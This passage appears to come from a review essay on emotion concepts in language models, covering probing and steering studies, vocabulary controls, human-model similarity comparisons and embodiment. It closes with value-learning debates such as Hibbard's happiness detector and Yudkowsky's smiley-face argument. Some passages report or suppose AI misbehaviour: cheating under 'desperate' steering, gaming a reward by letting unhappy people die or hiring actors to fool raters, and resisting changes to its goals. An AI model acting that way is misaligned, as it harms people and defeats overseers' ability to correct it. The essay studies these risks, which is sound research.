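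Barenholtz didn't run a language model on the 12-emotion stories, so the size of its advantage over static embeddings there is unknown. On sentences about pain that other researchers had used to study 25 language models, those models separated pain from the main control sentences with AUCs of 91–100%, compared with 85–88% for static embeddings. The embeddings did worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (66–71%), which every model could do. Barenholtz points out that the models' advantage could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind. Static embeddings ignore context, so their results are a lower limit on what word associations can do.

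This criticism doesn't apply to some of the evidence from Claude. Claude's "terrified" direction responded to a single changed digit in the Tylenol message, which hardly alters the average of the word embeddings. The criticism doesn't apply to steering either. Static embeddings can match a probe's accuracy, but they have no behaviour to change, so they can't explain why adding a "desperate" direction made Claude cheat more often. However, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) points out that we would still want to know whether such a direction represents desperation or just the words that surround "desperate".

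### Tests that are harder to pass with vocabulary

Keeman offers a set of short texts designed to make word associations less useful. In one, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed for six withdrawals. In the matched version, the fund has grown and the brother had co-signed the account when it was opened. The people, objects and length are nearly the same, but only the first man has a reason to be furious. There are 192 such pairs, none of which names the emotion. The set also includes 48 vivid passages that involve no emotion, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass, which can show whether a probe is detecting vivid writing instead of emotion.

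The pairs don't remove the problem completely. A standard sentiment dictionary distinguished the emotional versions from the neutral ones better than chance, because words like "died" and "wrong" were more common in the emotional versions. So testers should run static embeddings on these texts too. In Keeman's earlier study of 96 similar texts, probes on six language models separated the emotional and neutral versions perfectly. That result would be impressive if static embeddings did much worse.

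Mathematics allows a cleaner test because its concepts have exact definitions. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, calculated directions for 201 mathematical concepts in four open models, using a method like the one used for emotions. The directions reflected how closely two concepts were related, but not which one included the other, as rectangles include squares. Word statistics from the same texts captured this closeness at least as well, and once Gangloff subtracted what they explained, the directions no longer reflected it. However, a separate probe on the models' activity could detect whether a particular object was an instance of a concept, while the same probe failed on word statistics. The models therefore represented something that neither the usual directions nor the word statistics captured.

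Emotion concepts have a few one-way relations of this kind. Terror is a kind of fear, but plenty of fear isn't terror. A tester could check whether a model's activity reflects this one-way relation, not only whether "terrified" is close to "afraid", which word associations already predict.

### The replication on Gemma

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the emotion-mapping part of the Claude study with Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, in its version before training as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories following the original instructions, and Hollowell calculated the 171 directions from Gemma's activity as it processed the stories.

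Valence replicated well. The main line of variation among the directions correlated at .72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with .81 in Claude. Only 45 of the emotions had human ratings, so a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

The second line of variation correlated with arousal at .67, almost the same as Claude's .66, but Hollowell doesn't count this as a replication because the result depended on the choice of emotions and the layer. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to .43. In roughly the first half of the network, the correlation kept changing sign from layer to layer.

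Hollowell also measured how much of the map exists before Gemma does any real processing. The first thing the model does with a token is look up a fixed list of numbers for it. Hollowell averaged these lists over the same stories and built directions from the averages:

| Measurement | Averaged token lists | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | .48 | .72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | .18 | .67 |
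| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" (1 = same direction) | .96 | .99 |

Much of the map was therefore present from the start. The main exception was arousal, which the network seems to build during processing. This makes it harder to use the map as evidence of emotion concepts, because arousal depends least on fixed word associations but was also the least stable part of the map.

The clusters weren't very stable either. Hollowell sorted the directions into ten groups 50 times, with a different random starting point each time. The average agreement between runs was .69, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance. Anger and joy each had a fairly stable core of words, but words like "infatuated" and "bored" changed groups between runs, so Claude's odd grouping of "infatuated" with "worthless" might not appear in a second run.

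### Where the directions peak

Hollowell then ran the directions on 47,274 ordinary documents and found the token where each direction was most active. For 90 of the 171 emotions, this token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numerals came from anonymised chats, in phrases like "NAME_1 was overjoyed". A patent for a combustion engine was among the passages where the directions for "desperate" and "surprised" were most active.

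This is less of a problem than it seems, because random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66% of the time, compared with about 52% for the emotion directions). The passages around the peaks also usually had the right emotional content, and models may store a summary of a phrase at a comma or a name. The peaks are also evidence against the simplest version of the vocabulary objection, that the directions only detect the emotion word itself. Among the strongest documents for each emotion, 148 contained that word, and the peak fell on it in only nine of them.

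The overlap between emotions is more worrying. Eight of the ten directions in the joy family peaked on the same token. Hollowell also collected the 20 strongest passages for each of 16 words related to fear, and these 320 passages had only 72 different peaks. Gemma may have a single direction for all 16 words, at least where the directions are most active. So finding a direction for each of 171 words doesn't mean that the model has 171 emotion concepts.

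### When the procedure decides the result

Different models can agree closely if researchers study them in the same way. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, calculated directions for 21 emotions in several families of small models, then checked whether two models ranked the 210 pairs of emotions in the same order of similarity. Across five of the families, the rank correlations were .74 to .92. The models may agree because any system that learns to predict text arrives at the same arrangement of emotions, because they trained on much the same text, or because the arrangement is built into how people write about emotion. Jeong's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

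Jeong also compared two versions of a procedure in which a model generates text about each emotion and the researcher derives a direction for that emotion from the model's activity. The versions differed in eight details, such as which layer the researcher reads and whether the activity comes from the middle or the end of the text. A short description of the method would fit both versions, but the maps they produced of the same model were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of .02 for Mistral 7B and .03 for Llama 3.1 8B.

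All eight details changed at once, so we don't know which ones mattered. The number of texts is a likely cause, since one version used 50 per emotion and the other seems to have used one. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this number on 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. With eight stories on each side of a pair, the directions classified new stories well, with median AUCs of 81–93%. But two directions for the same pair, calculated from separate sets of stories, had a cosine similarity of only .39–.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 128 stories on each side, this rose to .91–.93. Good accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that another researcher, using different stories, would find the same direction.

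### Whose concept is in the stories

Hollowell's directions reflect how Gemma responds to emotion as Claude writes it. Any oddity in Claude's idea of an emotion would probably carry over to Gemma's direction, and the agreement between the two models would then give the false security that Jacobs and Wallach warned about. Reusing Claude's stories was still the right choice for a replication, because letting Gemma write its own would have changed both the stories and the model.

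van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, separated the two. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote a set of stories about the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets through both models. Valence appeared in all four combinations, with peak correlations of .72 to .83. Arousal depended on the writer:

| Model that processed the stories | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
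|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | .17 | .45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | .21 | .41 |

Even in Apertus, arousal was clearer with Gemma's stories than with its own. A researcher who had only the Apertus stories might have concluded that neither model represents arousal, when the weakness was in the stories. But there were only nine stories per emotion, very few by Scherbakov and colleagues' standards, and an unlucky batch would have affected both models in the same way. The difference may therefore come from these particular stories rather than from how Apertus writes in general.

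Scherbakov and colleagues found much less dependence on the writer. They had two large models write about two million stories in five languages and ten genres. Directions from one writer's stories classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with median AUCs above 99%. They also searched real conversations and web pages for the passages where each direction was most active. A third model checked these passages and found at least 16 good examples for nearly every pair of concepts. These results are evidence against quirks of a single writer, but weaker evidence against quirks that language models share, since both writers worked from the same one-sentence descriptions and the checker was also a model. The number of good examples also doesn't measure how often a direction responds to the wrong thing.

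### From stories to faces

Pictures contain none of the stories' words, so they are a much harder test. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that process both text and images. They calculated directions for Ekman's six emotions from seven sources: three sets of stories, faces from AffectNet and RAF-DB, and computer-generated portraits and scenes.

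Within a model, the text and image directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only .15 to .31, but the six emotions were arranged similarly in text and images. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best matched the text directions to the image directions for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. For every image source except RAF-DB, the similarity for the sixth emotion was .29 to .53, and all 27 comparisons were above a chance level based on shuffling. Some of this agreement may come from the method itself, because the researchers measured the six directions from their common average. Before rescaling, the directions therefore add up to zero, so any five determine the sixth.

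The steering results don't have this weakness. Adding a text direction while a model processed a photograph of a face changed its reading of the face about as much as adding an image direction did. In one model, steering with image directions changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces on average but the predicted gender for only 2%, so the steering wasn't simply disrupting the model's predictions in general.

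Emotion directions from different models were nearly perpendicular, as we would expect when each model has its own coordinates. Xing and colleagues matched the coordinates of two models using 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection unrelated to emotion. This raised the average similarity of the two models' directions from about zero to .47, and directions from one model could then steer the other.

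These results make it unlikely that the directions reflect only the vocabulary of one set of stories. Word associations could still play a part, because these models learn to describe pictures in words. A smiling face and a cheerful story might both activate a direction that mainly makes the model produce the word "happy". Most of the steering tests measured only the probability of the emotion word. In one test, steering towards anger or fear also made a model more likely to call a face dangerous, while steering towards happiness made it more likely to call the face safe, but a general sense of good and bad could also explain this.

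The choice of stories or pictures also affected the arrangement of the emotions more than the choice of model did. The similarities between emotions had a median correlation of .95 between models given the same source, but .66 between different sources in the same model. RAF-DB was the outlier, with disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger than in the other sources. A tester who used only RAF-DB might mistake a peculiarity of the dataset for a property of the model.

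### Controls to run, in order

A tester with a promising direction should start with the checks that take the least work, because failing one makes later results hard to interpret. None of these checks compares the model with people, so a direction could pass them all and still represent a concept that people don't have.

1. Recalculate the direction from a separate set of examples, and rerun any clustering with new random starting points. If the results change, they are mostly noise, and the tester needs more examples.
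2. Change the layer, the position in the text and the other details of the procedure one at a time. If a small change destroys the result, it belongs to the procedure as much as to the model.
3. Give static embeddings the same examples and the same test. If they do as well as the model, its accuracy is no evidence of anything beyond word associations, though it may still have the concept.
4. Use texts where the emotion changes and the words hardly do, such as the Tylenol doses, negated sentences and Keeman's pairs, along with vivid passages that involve no emotion. A direction that misses the changes is probably tracking vocabulary, and one that responds to the lathe is tracking vividness.
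5. Switch to another model's stories, then to human writing and, if the model can process them, pictures. If the direction works only on the original source, it may represent one writer's habits. If it works only on text, it may still be a concept, but a narrower one than people have.
6. Run the direction on ordinary documents and count its false alarms, with random directions for comparison. If most of the strongest passages have nothing to do with the emotion, the direction has the wrong name. If several emotions share the same passages, they may be one concept with several names.
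7. Steer with the direction or remove it, and compare the effect with that of random directions that disturb the model equally. When Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions from two small models, accuracy at judging whether tweets were positive or negative fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than with matched random directions. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. If there is no extra effect, the tester has no evidence that the model uses the direction for that task. It may still represent something, since Gangloff found that steering with mathematical directions had little effect on the text even though the directions reflected real relations between concepts.

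## Comparing the model's judgements with people's, and the part the body plays

Researchers usually compare similarities to find out whether a direction that passes those controls also matches a human concept. They measure how alike people think fear and anger are, measure the same similarity in a model, and repeat this for every pair of concepts on a list.

### Correlating two tables

A list of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four emotions give six similarities and 48 objects give 1,128. To fill in the model's table, a researcher can ask it the same questions as people or use its internal activity. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, give the formula for the second method. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's activity for items i and j, then

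dissimilarity of i and j = 1 − correlation(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The researchers calculate a second table for the same items from people's brain activity. The rank correlation between the two tables is the final score. This method can compare systems as different as a brain and a language model because it doesn't require matching parts of one to parts of the other.

But this is also the cause of the blind spot described earlier, which would let a model swap misery and joy undetected. The same can happen in two dimensions. Suppose that people and a model place four emotions like this, with valence first and arousal second:

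| Emotion | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Angry | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Calm | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Sad | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The model has valence backwards, so it puts excited where people put angry, and calm where they put sad. Yet all six distances are the same in both columns. Excited and sad are 2.83 apart, as are angry and calm, and the other four pairs are 2 apart. The two tables therefore correlate perfectly. Eight of the 24 ways to assign these four names to the four points keep every distance the same, so a third of the assignments would get a perfect correlation.

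Adding less symmetrical emotions can help reveal a reversal. If "terrified" is at (−2, 2) for both people and the model, then terror is close to anger for people but close to excitement for the model, and the rank correlation falls from 1 to about .24. However, if the model also reverses terror, to (2, 2), the correlation is perfect again. Detecting a complete reversal therefore requires evidence from outside the table, such as whether good news activates the "excited" direction. The steering results from Claude provide such evidence, since "blissful" made activities more attractive and "hostile" made them less so.

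The choice of emotions to test also matters, because a model could match people closely on a list like "happy, sad, angry, calm" without distinguishing between similar emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* lists pairs of emotions that differ in only one respect. Guilt and embarrassment differ in whether the feeling requires an audience, and fear and anxiety differ in whether the threat is present and identified.

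### Millions of odd-one-out judgements

The largest comparisons of this kind use everyday objects. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which participants pick which of three objects is least like the other two. Its 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triples. An earlier study had collected 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. Du and colleagues gave the same triples to GPT-3.5, as names and short descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, as pictures.

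They then gave each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, and adjusted the lists to predict the choices. If xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the lists for three objects, the probability of keeping i and j together and rejecting k is

p = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

If the product is 3 for an almond and a peanut, and 0.5 for a satellite and either nut, the satellite is the odd one out 86% of the time.

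Each position in the list is a dimension, and most of the dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because the human data had produced 66, so the matching number isn't a discovery. But 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above .4 with a human dimension. Only people had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things. The models made some finer distinctions than people did, for example between livestock and wild animals.

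GPT-3.5's dimensions predicted 56.7% of its own choices, Gemini's predicted 63.4% of its own, and people's predicted 64.1% of theirs, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These figures don't measure how closely the models' dimensions match people's, so a model with orderly but very strange ideas about objects could score just as well.

Du and colleagues also found that a model's answers and its internal activity can give quite different tables. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that processes images and text, the table from its answers correlated .70 with the human table, while the table from its activity correlated only .42. For Llama 3.1, the figures were .51 and .49. A tester who used only Qwen2-VL's activity would have underestimated its agreement with people.

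To compare the dimensions with brain activity, the researchers used scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They predicted each photograph's position on the 66 dimensions, then compared the resulting similarities between photographs with the similarities between patterns of brain activity. Gemini's dimensions matched the brain activity about 85% as well as the dimensions from human judgements did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. The match was closest in regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. This is some evidence that the agreement isn't peculiar to the odd-one-out task. But a system needs only fairly broad categories to match these regions, because the regions themselves respond to broad categories, and comparing similarities has the same limitation with brain data as with any other data.

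### Newer models on the same task

Those two models are now very old, but two studies from 2026 tested newer ones on the same objects. E and colleagues used 453,642 human judgements to test Qwen3-VL. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 23 closed models on 500 triples, using people's most common choice as the correct answer.

| Model | Compared with | Agreement | Ceiling |
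|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B, answering at once | One person's choice | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, reasoning first | One person's choice | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | Most common choice | 56% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most common choice | 51% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most common choice | 48% | 86% |

The ceilings differ because one person's choice is harder to predict than a group's. GPT-5.5, the best of the 23 closed models, was still 30 points below the ceiling. More capable models did not reliably match people better. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, scored 55%, while GPT-5.4 scored 39%, which is what a program that always named the same position would get. How the models were asked may explain part of the gap. Athreya and Malladi's prompt asked only for a number, and Qwen3-VL did much worse when it had to answer at once.

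A model can make a different choice from people and still have the same concept. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, people chose by colour and GPT-3.5 chose by whether the objects were protective. Someone who groups a red helmet with a grey shield may have the same concept of red as someone who groups the helmet with a tomato, but give colour less weight.

E and colleagues tried to teach models to weigh these properties as people do. For each human choice, they estimated which of the 66 human dimensions had mattered most, had a language model write an explanation in those terms, and trained Qwen3-VL on the explanations. Agreement rose to 56–57% for all three model sizes. Simply telling the smallest model which dimension mattered had lowered its score from 53% to 49%. The training may be useful, but it is supervised learning from human choices, so the higher agreement isn't evidence of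 which concepts the model forms without such help.

### Typical members, definitions and use

People's categories also have internal structure. For example, most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this with 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They clustered the internal activity of more than 40 models and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about .55 at their best layers. Static word embeddings did about as well, so word associations are enough to produce this much agreement.

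The models matched people's judgements of typicality much less well. Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of each item was to its representation of the item's category, such as "robin" and "bird". For most models, the correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings was below .2. This may underestimate what the models have learned, because people answered a direct question about typicality, while the researchers only measured distances between the models' representations. Qwen2-VL's activity also matched people less well than its answers did.

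They also conclude that models compress information more heavily than people do and lose nuance as a result. Their score is the sum of the information needed to identify an item's group and the spread of items within each group, and the models' clusters scored better than human categories. But their clustering method forms groups with little spread, which gave the models' clusters a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

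People also hedge more than models in at least some cases. In one experiment from *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine judgements, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 belonged with them. Only two of the 11 thought it likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten runs, because 41 is odd like the others. The people seem to have considered both whether the numbers were odd and how close they were. This example was picked because the disagreement was extreme, so it doesn't show how often models behave this way.

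Comparing similarities also works only if the model has one stable concept to compare. Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that models often misapplied concepts they could define, tested this. They asked each model for an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did badly on another test, in which it wrote new questions about a topic, answered them and graded the answers. About a third of its grades differed from those a model that understood the topic would have given. A table of similarities wouldn't reveal either problem, since a model can rate slant rhyme as closely related to rhyme and still be unable to produce one.

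### What models learn about the senses

The human dimensions that Du and colleagues' models lacked were mostly visual, which suggests that text leaves out some of what people learn through their senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, comparing people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models' ratings matched people's well on features that don't depend on the senses, less well on sensory features, and least well on features tied to movement.

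Pictures may fill part of the gap. Gemini, which received pictures, shared more dimensions with people than GPT-3.5 did, including some for shape and texture. But the two models also differed in other ways. And pictures don't always bring a model's judgements close to people's. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports that GPT-4o agreed with people on only 47% of odd-one-out judgements about materials, when guessing would give 33% agreement.

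These results suggest that valence may be the easiest part of an emotion concept for a language model to learn, because writers constantly make it clear whether something is welcome or unwelcome. The feeling of a racing heart or the urge to run should be harder. A model can still learn that frightened people have racing hearts from stories, which often mention it. Asking the model which emotions go with a racing heart would therefore mostly test that knowledge, which a person who had never been frightened could also have.

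### Whether an emotion concept needs a body

Constructionists have a deeper reason to care about the body. On their view, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and prepares for it, a process called allostasis. Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026), in *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, explain that feelings arise from this process as a rough summary of the body's state. When a person interprets such a feeling as fear, the concept of fear also helps the brain predict what will happen next and prepare the body for it. If that is the concept's purpose, a text-only model can't use it that way, because it has no body to prepare.

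People often use emotion concepts for states they aren't in. A calm nurse can recognise panic in a patient, work out what caused it and predict what will help, without panicking herself. A language model can do much of this too. For example, Claude's "afraid" direction responded to a dangerous dose of Tylenol, even though Claude can't take Tylenol.

A constructionist can answer that the nurse has been afraid before, learned the concept partly by applying it to her own body, and may draw on that experience when she looks at the patient. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the claim, because the body is now necessary for learning the concept rather than for each use of it. Researchers can test whether people's descriptions of their bodies can replace that experience. If they can't, a model that learned only from text should make particular mistakes, most likely about sensations that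 people rarely put into words.

Functionalists would put less weight on the body. They identify an emotion by its causes and its effects on perception, thought and action, so other materials could in principle fill the same role. The test is still hard to pass. *Functional Emotion Without Character* accepts that steering changes what Claude does, but points out that nobody has yet shown the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that emotions bring about in people. It also argues that regulating a body is what makes things good or bad for the system itself. That argument is about having emotions and a lasting character, not about having the concepts.

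Under the five tests of sameness, this dispute is mostly about causal role. A text-only model could match the part of the role that involves other people, such as explaining and predicting their behaviour, but lack the part that involves regulating one's own body. The missing part matters a great deal for a robot that has to look after itself, but much less for a model meant to notice that a user is frightened.

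### Agents with simulated bodies

Some researchers have started to build the bodily part. Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, simulated two agents that receive sights, sounds and signals from an artificial body. The agents attend to the same thing, and each sorts its own experiences into categories. One then proposes a sign for what they have observed, and the other accepts it with probability

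r = min(1, P(listener's state | speaker's sign) / P(listener's state | listener's own sign))

The listener accepts the speaker's sign 30% of the time if that sign makes the listener's internal state 0.3 times as probable as the listener's own sign does. Neither agent can see the other's internal state, and nobody tells them which sign is correct.

Agents that communicated with this check formed clearer and more similar categories than agents that accepted signs without it or didn't communicate. Communication also worked when the researchers gave the agents bodies that reacted differently. It changed the agents' categories more than the way they represented what they sensed. This supports the constructionist idea that people can share emotion concepts even though their bodies respond differently. It is weaker support for the idea that text-only models can share those concepts, because the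 agents had different bodies and text-only models have none. The naming game is also designed to produce agreement, so the agents' agreement doesn't show that they have anything like the human concept of fear.

Nomura and colleagues gave the symbols a bodily purpose. Each of their two agents has an energy level and a temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 5, and prefers some of the 36 possible combinations to others. It can eat, play, sleep, warm up or cool down. Eating raises energy by two points, while warming up lowers it by one. The agents use 15 symbols to choose these actions. When one agent proposes a symbol and the other rejects it, the proposer shifts its preferences towards the results of the symbol its partner wanted. Over time, the agents came to prefer similar bodily states, and the symbols came to stand for ways of reaching them.

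Some of this agreement was built in, because the agents shared one rule for turning symbols into actions and the updates pushed their preferences together. The symbols are also closer to "eat something" than to "grief". But they have the function constructionists describe, so they help clarify the question about text-only models. A language model trained on a record of the agents' symbols and actions could learn to predict what they would do next, and perhaps give them good advice, without a temperature of its own to control.

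## Proposals to learn human values from expressed happiness or from unlabelled data

In value learning, a machine works out what people value instead of following a written specification. An early proposal, in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), relied on emotion recognition. Hibbard wanted machines far more intelligent than people to have an inborn love of humanity. He proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the trained detector permanently into more powerful machines as the source of their rewards. The more powerful machines would learn to do whatever made people happy and avoid whatever made them unhappy.

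Hibbard preferred this to fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also saw a loophole in a simple version of his own plan. Suppose nine people rate 8 out of 10 for happiness and a tenth person rates 2. Their average is 7.4, but it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies, so a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. Hibbard suggested that the machines should be more like a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed, but he gave no formula for this.

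Hibbard's plan depends on a detector that has learned happiness. If engineers train the detector on labelled faces, it will instead learn which expressions people posed or what emotions strangers saw in them.

### The argument about tiny smiley faces

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised Hibbard's plan. He asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. If the detector counted these as smiles, making trillions of them would produce far more reward than pleasing a few billion people.

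Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognised expressions better than people do and would not mistake smiley faces for human ones. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that the mistake looks stupid only to people who know what the designers wanted. The machine's code determines its goals, so the machine doesn't treat the code as instructions to send back if the result seems wrong. Nobody will think to label molecular faces "not a smile" while the machine is too weak to make them, and by the time it can, it is too powerful to correct.

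*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) developed this into a more general argument. A machine can easily tell a tiny molecular smiley face from a human face and still count both as smiles. People do much the same when they say that the Mona Lisa, a painting, is smiling. If the training data contain smiles, frowns, cats and boats, the labels fit both a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces and one that doesn't.

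Yudkowsky supports this with a calculation about black-and-white pictures, simplified here to pictures of four pixels. Four pixels can form 16 pictures, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 ways remain. Each of the six unlabelled pictures is a smile in exactly half of these, so the labels alone give no guidance about it. To classify it, a learner has to rely on inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some ways of generalising to others.

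The calculation means that a machine's inductive bias has to match ours. It doesn't prove that machines can't learn about happiness, because it applies equally to trees, which they learn to recognise very well. Yudkowsky thought a match unlikely for concepts like happiness because their boundaries depend on many other values, including some that no past case has involved. His example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was bitterly disputed in public. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no effect on the labels.

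Yudkowsky also points out that even a perfect concept of a smile would be dangerous, since a machine could get its reward by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. This objection has less force against Hibbard's proposal, in which the machine would value happiness and use voices and body language as well as faces. By 2004, Hibbard had changed the plan so that the detector would keep learning, with people's agreement as its reward. People could then correct the detector when it encountered something new, which partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that the corrections stop too early. But this works only while people can give their agreement freely, and Yudkowsky expected the machine to mass-produce things that resembled people saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

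### Having the concept, having it in time, and acting on it

In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He said a superintelligent machine might turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people. His argument is hard to dispute now that any good language model can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person.

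People have argued at length on internet forums about whether this refutes Yudkowsky. His critics often quote a 2008 passage in which he ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. DeepMind's AlphaGo later came close to this in the game of Go. One of its networks, which had learned from expert games and then from playing itself, won 85% of its games against a strong conventional program without looking ahead. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he doubted a very intelligent machine would care about human values, not that it would understand them.

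Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three claims: that a model has the concept of happiness or goodness, that it acquires the concept while people can still change its goals, and that people can make it act on the concept.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", since no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". His critics are right that this is a claim about what machines can learn, not only about what they will care about. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) considers whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think the problem is easier, given how well GPT-4 followed directions and kept within moral limits. He argues that a usable function that judges outcomes roughly as people do has turned out to be easier to get than they expected. He doesn't accuse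 them of having thought that AIs would never understand human values.

*Alignment is proven tractable* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that we can't wait until a machine easily understands our intentions before giving it values, because by then it may resist any change to its goals. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a similar point in the comments on *Magical Categories*, arguing that a machine could be good enough at programming to build more intelligent successors but still understand human values too poorly to give them the right goals. Another commenter objected that a machine too dumb to understand values would be too dumb to be a threat.

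So far, events have gone better than Bostrom and Bensinger feared. Language models understood everyday moral concepts well before they could do much AI research, and companies still retrain them routinely. This supports the view in *varieties of doom* that AIs will probably understand what we mean, contrary to what Bostrom expected. But some of Yudkowsky's defenders care about a more demanding concept, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. Nobody knows what people would want then, so we can't check whether a model has learned this concept early enough.

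A detector that is almost always right can still be a poor goal for a machine that searches through many plans. Suppose a machine considers a million plans, of which ten would make people very happy. The detector gives the top score to all ten, but also to 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 bad plans. Although the detector is 99.9% accurate, a machine that picks a top-scoring plan at random has only about a 1% chance (10/1,010) of picking a good one. A model's ability to answer moral questions correctly is therefore weak evidence that its answers would make a safe goal.

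### What looks happy to a rater

Some of the detector's mistakes will be random, but others will follow the mistakes of the people who labelled its training data. Suppose raters label 1,000 video clips and get 50 of them wrong. A model with a perfect concept of happiness will agree with 95% of the labels, while a model that has learned "what looks happy to a human rater" will agree with all of them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it will favour the second model, and a more capable model will be better at learning which mistakes raters make.

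This rival is much harder to detect than the smile detector, because more labelled clips will never expose it. The tester needs cases where someone knows the raters are wrong. The frustrated smiles that Hoque and colleagues recorded are a good example, because a model trained on viewers' guesses would learn to call many of them delighted.

The difference matters even more once a machine acts on the concept. A machine whose goal was for raters to see happy people might hire actors if that were cheaper than making people happy. Hiring actors wouldn't help if the goal were for people to be happy. If each rater watches for 15 seconds, the actors need to be convincing for only that long. Developers could ask the people in the clips how they felt, which would correct many honest mistakes, but the machine could then learn "what people report as happiness" instead.

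### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) describes how a model might learn the right concept from imperfect labels. He starts with what a model can learn before anyone gives it labels.

A computer that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict whatever they did, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody would know where to find them among the molecules. The same would be true of the trees in a forest simulated this way. Yet when neural networks learn to make predictions from unlabelled data, researchers often find a single neuron or direction that responds to trees.

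Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. Someone predicting events far from a tree may need to know that the tree is there, but not where each molecule of its bark is, because countless other small events obscure each molecule's effects. Keeping only the information that is relevant at a distance saves a great deal of memory and computation, so any learner with limited memory or computation should find the concept useful. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that values are a property of humans roughly as branching patterns are a property of trees. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict things will represent human values in some simple way.

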